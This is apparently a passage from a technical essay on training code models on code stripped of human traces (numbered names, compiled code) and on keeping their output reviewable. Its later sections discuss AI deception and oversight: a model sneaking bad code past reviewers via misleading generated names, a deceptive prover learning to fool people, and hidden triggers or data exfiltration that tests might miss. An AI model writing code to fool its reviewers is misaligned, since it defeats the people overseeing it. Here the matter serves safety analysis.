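A few teams have put treated code into the training data. *DOBF* (2021) trained models to recover the original names in code where numbered ones had replaced them. In *ObscuraCoder* (2025), Paul, Yang and colleagues trained models from random weights on a mixture that included code with numbered names. Their largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, solved 14.8% of the tasks on a benchmark that requires programs to use libraries, compared with 10.8% for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On a benchmark covering five programming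 languages, the two models scored 23.6% and 16.7% respectively.

Treated code therefore helped when the researchers added it to ordinary code. The mixture held 272 billion tokens: 120 billion of text, 64 billion of untouched source code, 58 billion of pairs showing the same program before and after treatment, and only 30 billion of treated code alone. The pairs taught the model which names people would choose, which someone removing human traces would want to leave out.

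The benefit depended on when the model trained on the pairs. When Paul and colleagues trained a finished ordinary model on 8 billion tokens of them, its scores barely changed. An obvious next experiment is to train the same 2.8-billion-parameter design on the treated code alone. This would need more treated code than they used, but a tool can produce it by numbering the names in any corpus.

### AlphaDev and learning without examples

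AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, learned to write short assembly programs without any human programs to imitate. It treats programming as a single-player game in which each move adds an instruction. After each move, the system runs the program on test inputs and earns a higher reward for more correct outputs and for faster code. Over many games, a neural network learns which moves tend to lead to high rewards.

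AlphaDev's best-known results are routines for sorting a few numbers. Its routine for three numbers uses 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best earlier version, and its routine for five uses 42 instead of 46. One saving came from removing an unnecessary comparison. If an earlier step has ensured that B is no larger than C, the smallest of A, B and C is the smaller of A and B, so the program doesn't need to check C.

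LLVM's developers added AlphaDev's routines to their standard C++ library. Sorting became up to 70% faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The library still sorts long lists with a method that people designed, and AlphaDev improved only the small routines which that method calls.

Sorting a few numbers suits this approach unusually well. A routine that only compares and moves numbers behaves the same way for any inputs with the same relative order. Three numbers have only 13 possible orders, counting ties, and five have 541, so tests can cover every case. Most software doesn't have a small, complete set of tests. AlphaDev also learned each task separately, and its programs had at most a few dozen instructions, so its results don't suggest that the same search could produce a web server from random moves.

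Reinforcement learning from tests could still be useful after a model has trained on compiled code. The model would already know many working patterns and could then improve by trial and error, without human ratings. The tests would contain some information about people if the task did, but far less than a corpus of millions of programs would.

### Longer code and missing purposes

Low-level code is longer than source code that does the same thing. LLM Compiler could accept 16,000 tokens, and 67% of the files in a standard benchmark were too long for it. Even after the team split the long files into separate functions, 18% of the pieces were still too long. Unoptimized IR was hardest for the models Jiang and colleagues tested, several of which failed to finish many programs.

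Current models accept much longer inputs, but a longer program still takes more compute to process and leaves less room for the rest of a project. Optimization shortens programs as well as reducing differences in style. The 100,000 functions used to test the 2023 model averaged 17 instructions before optimization and 6.5 afterwards. As the ComPile figures showed, a tokenizer made for IR can also make the input several times shorter.

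Standardized source code can be shorter than the original. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) found that line breaks made up 14.6% of the tokens in code given to Claude 3.7 and 17.5% for Gemini 1.5. Indentation made up another 8 to 9%. Most programming languages don't need either, though Python does.

The loss of information about a program's purpose is harder to make up for. One function in the 2023 experiment checks whether a number lies between 65 and 90, then whether it lies between 97 and 122, and treats 32 as a special case. Anyone familiar with character codes would recognize uppercase letters, lowercase letters and the space. A model trained only on machine code could learn that these ranges often occur together and copy the pattern correctly without linking the numbers to an alphabet.

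Knowing a program's purpose matters most when the program needs to be changed or repaired. A model can find a loop that runs past the end of an array without knowing what the program is for. But if a bus company raises its age limit for free travel from five to six, a function that checks for the old limit still runs without errors, and only information from outside the program can show that it is now wrong.

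Details that nobody thought to write down also depend on the code's purpose. In the bus fare function, half of a 275-cent fare is 137 cents, because whole-number division in C rounds down. A model trained on text that covers ticket prices might output a question about whether the company wants to round up, or to the nearest five cents. Without such training, it would have no basis for treating the rounding as a decision.

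### Giving the model a task without English

A model trained only on compiled code can't follow a request in English, so someone has to state the task in another form, usually as tests, types or formal specifications.

Tests give inputs together with the correct outputs. Four tests for the bus fare function might be:

| Age | Full fare | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 0 |
| 5 | 300 | 300 |
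| 64 | 300 | 300 |
| 65 | 300 | 150 |

These tests check both age limits exactly, but a function that charges everyone over 64 a flat 150 cents would also pass. The user needs at least one more test with a different full fare. The user should also keep some tests hidden from the model to catch programs that memorize the answers.

A developer could teach a model to produce functions from tests without human labels. A script would run functions from the corpus on random inputs, record the outputs, and train the model to produce each function from its inputs and outputs. This is simple for functions that take numbers and harder for those that read files or follow pointers through memory.

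Test results can also help correct a model. In ISA-Bench, a model that failed could try up to four more times, each time with an error report or a comparison of its outputs with the correct ones. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning solved 1 puzzle on first attempts and 24 with retries. Pola and colleagues described the puzzles in English, but a comparison of outputs is only a list of numbers.

A function's type restricts the kinds of values it takes and returns. The bus fare function takes two whole numbers and returns one, which rules out very little. Some languages have more informative types. In Haskell, a function that turns a list of any kind of item into a list of the same kind can only rearrange, drop or repeat the items, because it can't depend on what the items are. That type helps describe sorting, though it doesn't require the result to be in order. Assembly keeps almost no types, so a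 developer who wants to use them would have to store them alongside the code during training.

A formal specification states what must be true of every result. For fares of zero or more, the bus rule is:

- if age < 5, then result = 0
- if 5 ≤ age < 65, then result = full
- if age ≥ 65, then 2 × result ≤ full < 2 × result + 2

The last line requires rounding down, so for a full fare of 275 it allows only 137. An automatic solver can check a short function like this one against the rule for all possible inputs by reasoning about the formulas. Loops are harder because the solver usually needs a statement of what stays true on every pass through the loop. No tool can settle every case.

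Specifications are easy to get wrong. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns a list of zeros satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If passengers of the same age must stay in their original order, the specification needs another line to require that.

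The easiest specification is often another program. The user writes a slow, simple version in C, compiles it, and asks the model for a faster program that does the same thing. The 2023 compiler model and the superoptimizers both worked this way, and the user needs only ordinary programming skills. A checking tool can then try to prove that the two versions are equivalent. If it can't, the user has to rely on tests.

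These methods suit work that engineers can define exactly, such as compression, arithmetic, compilers or circuit design. They suit websites much less well, because a website's quality depends partly on how users react to it. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this limit when they wrote that systems without human models need fully specified tasks.

An ordinary language model could translate English requests into tests or formulas. The technical model would receive only this specification, which people can inspect. But the translator would have a detailed model of people, and it could omit an essential condition through carelessness or deception. Engineers would have to check the specification as carefully as they now check code, though the specification should usually be much shorter.

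Tests also allow the missing comparison. Researchers could prepare one collection of programs as ordinary source code, as standardized source code and as cleaned, optimized machine code. They would train three models of the same size from random weights, one on each version, with the same computing power, and give each the same tasks, specified as tests. If the machine-code model solved nearly as many tasks as the model trained on ordinary source code, the treatment would have reduced ability only slightly. If it solved far fewer, further runs with more data would show whether the gap closes or whether the model needs something that only the human version of the code contains.

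## Keeping the model's code readable for human reviewers

Training on standardized or compiled code doesn't teach a model to write code that people can read. If every variable in its training data has a name like `v0`, its own variables will too, and if it was trained on machine code, it will output machine code. People check programs partly by reading them, and they rely on the names, comments and familiar structure that standardizing or compiling removes.

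Suppose a model that trained on numbered names writes the loop that adds up a family's bus fares and gets one line wrong:

```c
v3 = v3 + f0(v2, v0[v4]);
```

With the original names, the same line would be:

```c
total = total + fare(full, ages[i]);
```

The `fare` function takes the age first and the full price second. A reviewer of the named version can see that the line passes them in the wrong order, but a reviewer of the numbered version first has to work out what `v0`, `v2` and the inputs of `f0` stand for. The compiler accepts the line because ages and prices are both whole numbers. The program would then treat a full fare of 300 cents as the age and a ten-year-old's age as the price, and charge the child half of 10 cents, or 5 cents.

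### What names and layout do for reviewers

In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt had 72 professional C# developers look for mistakes in 15-line functions whose identifiers were full words, three-letter abbreviations or single letters. Developers found 0.78 logic mistakes a minute with full words, 19% faster than with abbreviations or single letters (about 0.66 a minute for each). The type of name had no significant effect on how fast they found syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which people can spot without understanding the code.

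Descriptive names probably help more in treated code than they did in this experiment, because even the single-letter functions here began with a comment that gave the function's purpose and the meaning of each letter. The developers also knew that every function contained a mistake, which a reviewer normally doesn't know.

How much descriptive names help may also depend on the reader's experience. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin et al.) reports an experiment in which 88 Java developers found logic mistakes about 14% faster when the code used longer, more descriptive names. Only the more experienced developers showed a clear benefit.

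Names can also make code harder to understand. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine developers to explain what six functions from popular Java libraries do. For each function, one group saw the original variable names. The other group started with single letters and got the names back in two stages, so that group's times understate how long the code would take to understand without any names.

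| Function | Names shown from the start | Names hidden at first |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse part of a list | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| Find the first of several phrases | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| Extract text between two markers | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| Repeat a text | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
| Replace several characters | 4.5–10 minutes, two of four people wrong | 8–12 minutes, all correct |
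| Shorten a text in the middle | One person wrong, one gave up | Similar times, all correct |

In the last two functions, the names were misleading. One variable held a length, but its name suggested a piece of text. In the function that replaces characters, people saw the names `searchChars` and `replaceChars` and assumed that the function swapped one phrase for another. The people who had started without names studied the code first and didn't make this mistake. The groups were tiny, but Avidan and Feitelson hadn't gone looking for bad names, and half of their six functions had some.

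*Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, a 2021 experiment, found that splitting a calculation into steps with well-named intermediate variables helped comprehension most in the functions that people found hardest. Optimizing compilers remove such variables.

Indentation may have the largest effect on readability. Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Indentation in Source Code*, found that people took 179% longer to answer questions about Java code without it. Most earlier experiments had found no clear effect, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a formatter can easily restore indentation.

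It is less clear how many mistakes reviewers catch in practice. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects. Reviewers can often comment on names or documentation by looking only at the changed lines, but they have to understand the whole change to find a functional defect. Functional defects would be even harder to find in treated code.

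### Keeping one readable style in the corpus

A developer could keep the training data somewhat readable by giving every program the same layout, short functions and names from a fixed list. Avidan and Feitelson mention a proposal by Caprile and Tonella to standardize names this way, with a lexicon of concepts and rules for combining them. Standard names would help hide who wrote the code, because people tend to choose different words for the same thing. Avidan and Feitelson cite a study in which two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time.

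The list could limit what the model learns about people by including technical words such as `index`, `length` and `buffer` and leaving out words such as `passenger` and `child`. But reviewers can spot the mistake in the bus fare program because of the names `ages` and `full`. With `values` and `limit` in their place, the line would be almost as hard to check as the numbered version. This approach suits a sorting library much better than a ticketing system, though a developer might have excluded the ticketing system from the corpus anyway.

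The developer would probably also need a language model to assign names across millions of files, and the technical model would then learn that model's naming mistakes. An ordinary style guide is little help, because most naming conventions cover capitalization and give almost no guidance on meaning.

### Translating the output with a fixed tool

Another option is to train on a compact form of the code and convert the model's output into a readable one. SimPy, a compact version of Python that researchers presented in 2024, uses shorter symbols for keywords and drops much of the spacing and punctuation. Every program keeps the same syntax tree, so a tool can convert it to ordinary Python and back. In the researchers' tests, SimPy reduced the number of tokens by 13.5% for Code Llama and 10.4% for GPT-4.

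Converting a syntax tree back into readable code adds no human judgement and can't change what the program does, provided the tool is correct. But the tool can restore only what the tree contains, so it can recover the programmer's names from SimPy, which keeps them, and not from a corpus that replaced them with numbered names.

A developer can avoid this problem when the model is changing an existing program. A tool replaces the names with numbers, stores the names where the model can't access them, and restores them after the model has made its changes. New variables would still have only numbers. An old name could also become wrong. If the model starts using `v2` for the discounted price, the tool will still label it `full`, and a reviewer may think it holds the full price.

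### Recovering names with a second model

A second model, trained on ordinary text and code, could add names and explanations to the technical model's output. If the output is machine code, a decompiler has to turn it into source-like code first. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) reviews 66 studies of this problem. Decompilers that use neural networks can produce more natural code, but some of it behaves differently from the original.

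Researchers usually test naming by removing the names from compiled programs and asking a model to guess them. They split each name into words and compare the guess with the original. Precision is the share of guessed words that are right, recall is the share of original words that the model found, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the original is `getUserMessage` and the model guesses `get_message`, precision is 100%, recall is 67% and F1 is 80%.

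*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Shang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on binary code, using 2,000 functions from 12 well-known C projects, including FFmpeg and OpenSSL. On code for 64-bit Intel and AMD chips, the average F1 was 20.7% and the best was 26.8%, from a version of Code Llama. Three older systems built for binary code scored between 3% and 11%.

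Those 16 models date from January 2024 or earlier, but newer ones have not done much better on a different set of programs. *Reforge* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on functions from 15 small C programs written for the purpose. Average F1 ranged from 18% to 29% across the models. More than half of the guesses shared no words with the original, and at most 7.1% matched it exactly. Koller and Schmidt treat the figures as illustrative because the programs were few and artificial.

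A low score doesn't always mean a bad name, since people also disagree about names. None of the developers in Avidan and Feitelson's study gave the phrase-finding function its original name. Koller and Schmidt therefore scored the guesses again by meaning, which gave credit for "matrix multiplication" when the original was "mat multiply". They estimate that only about 8% of all guesses had wrongly scored zero on F1. Most of the other guesses that scored zero were no closer in meaning to the original than a random name.

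Koller and Schmidt suggest that the limit is mainly the information left in the code, because very different models did poorly on the same functions. Once they excluded the decompiler's automatic labels, a typical function contained only two meaningful words. If they are right, more context, such as a function's callers, would help more than a stronger model. But the models they tested are about a year old, and nobody has published the same test on the strongest current systems.

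Models named the same function about equally well at the lowest and highest optimization levels. But the number of functions that could be tested fell from 220 to 132, partly because the compiler had merged some into others. A reviewer would therefore have fewer but larger functions to read in optimized code.

Translating whole functions is harder to evaluate. In *Asm2SrcEval*, Hamedi, Jelodar and colleagues (2025) had five small models translate about 700 samples of assembly into C++. The best model scored 0.47 and the worst 0.28 on a measure of how closely the sequence of words matches the original C++, where 1 is a perfect match. None of the measures involved running the translations, so a translation could score well and still compute the wrong result.

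All these tests used compiled versions of code that people had written. Decompilers rely on patterns that compilers typically produce, so they may do worse on machine code that a model wrote directly.

### A plausible name can hide a mistake

Names help reviewers find mistakes because they record what the programmer intended, which reviewers can compare with what the code does. When a second model names finished code, it has to infer the intention from that code, including any mistakes in it.

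In the faulty bus fare program, `v2` is in the position where `fare` expects an age, and `v0` supplies the prices. A sensible naming model could therefore produce this:

```c
total = total + fare(age, fullFares[i]);
```

The line now looks correct because it seems to add up several tickets for one passenger, and nothing in the function suggests otherwise. The mistake is visible only where another part of the program calls the function with a list of ages. A reviewer might have done better with the numbered version, which at least makes it obvious that someone has to check what the numbers mean.

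The naming model could reduce this risk by using the specification as well as the code and marking its names as guesses. Koller and Schmidt suggest showing analysts a short list of candidate names. In their test, the best of three guesses was closer to the original than the first guess for 14 to 27% of functions, depending on the model. The reviewer would have to choose, though, because the models never gave a lower-ranked guess a higher confidence score than the first.

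A tool can also check whether some names are accurate. If the second model names a function `sort`, the tool can test that the function's output is in order and contains the same items as its input. Names without a precise meaning, such as `prepareData`, can't be tested this way.

A more serious problem arises if the technical model is trying to get bad code past its reviewers. It could learn to write bad code that the second model describes as harmless, especially if developers reward it for output that passes review.

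### Training a model to write for reviewers

Developers could instead train the technical model to write clearly. In 2024, OpenAI researchers tried this on school mathematics problems with a method called a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, learns to judge whether they are correct. The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in some rounds and wrong ones in others. The verifier then retrains on both kinds.

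People also checked solutions under time pressure. As training went on, they became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the deceptive prover's. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder to check.

The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to follow, even though no person rated them during training. However, the models had already trained on human text, so what was clear to the verifier was likely to be clear to people too. If both models trained only on compiled code, the prover might learn to write code that a small model can check easily but people can't read. The deceptive prover's result is also a warning, because rewarding it for convincing a verifier made it better at fooling people, whom it had never trained against.

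A wider objection is that training a model to write for reviewers teaches it about reviewers, which removing human style from the training code was meant to avoid. Garrabrant and Shah had discussed this objection for reasoning in general.

A fixed style guide can give a model much less information about people than their feedback can. A guide with 100 yes-or-no rules supplies at most 100 bits about the people who chose them, however many programs the model trains on. Each approval or rejection by a reviewer can supply up to one bit, so a million reviews could supply up to a million bits, though the real total would be lower because many verdicts are predictable.

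The kind of information matters even more. From a rule that functions must have fewer than 40 lines, a model could infer that readers have trouble with long ones. To learn which mistakes tired reviewers miss, it would need something else, and a record of approved and rejected programs might help. The reply works well for layout and structure, which a program can enforce. It is weaker for names, because a rule that names must be meaningful requires the model to learn what words mean to people.

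### Proof and tests in place of reading

People may not need to read a program if a tool can check it against an exact specification of what it must do. In translation validation, a tool tries to prove that a particular compiler output does the same thing as its input. Alive2 does this for LLVM's optimizations, although it checks loops only up to a limited number of iterations. If an engineer wrote a simple program as the specification, the same kind of tool could check the model's faster version against it, and people would need to review only the simple program.

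Decompilers can provide a similar guarantee in the other direction. Abusabha and Hwang describe FoxDec, which uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify the control flow it recovers from a binary. In another system, Decompetition, people revise the recovered source until it compiles to the same bytes as the original. A reviewer can then be sure that the source matches the program, even if its names are poor. But neither method makes the code easy to read, and an exact match requires the right compiler and settings.

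A proof covers only the properties stated in the specification. A function proved to sort a list correctly could also send a copy of the list to another computer. So the specification has to rule out side effects, or the developer has to run the code without network access. The specification may also need to limit time and memory.

Tests are easier to write but much weaker against a deliberate trap. The bus fare function has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. If it misbehaved for exactly one of them, a million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding it. Someone reading the source would probably notice an `if` statement for one strange combination of age and price, so reading still adds protection where a full proof isn't available.

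### Letting AI write binaries directly

Some people expect human-readable code to disappear. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk coding was a top job for decades* (2026) quotes Musk's prediction that people would stop coding, perhaps by the end of 2026, because "the AI just creates the binary directly". According to Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026), he made the remarks at a staff meeting at xAI, his AI company, and also predicted that compilers would become unnecessary.

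So far, the code AI writes is mostly source code, which people can still read. Anthropic says AI now generates most of the code merged into its systems, according to Allwork.Space.

In *Does code quality still matter* (2026), a programmer who has written a book about making code fit the human mind agrees that long functions and obscure names would stop mattering if people no longer worked with code. But the programmer doubts that language models will write machine code directly, because it isn't portable. Machine code for an Intel chip won't run on an ARM chip, whereas a compiler can produce both versions from one source file.

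Maintenance is another obstacle. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* argues that nobody can debug or extend software that may change unpredictably each time a model regenerates it. Engineers can compare two versions of source code line by line, but comparing binaries is much harder because a small change can move thousands of addresses. Investigators would also have no source to examine after a failure.

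Other proposals keep the source code but drop human review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents make human inspection unnecessary, and cites research suggesting that reviews are better at spreading knowledge within a team than at finding deep bugs. If agents did all the reviewing, the technical model could write code in whatever form suited those agents. But to understand what people want from a program, a reviewing agent would need the kind of model of people that the treated corpus was meant to keep out. Engineers would also have to decide how far to trust the agent's verdicts on code they couldn't read.
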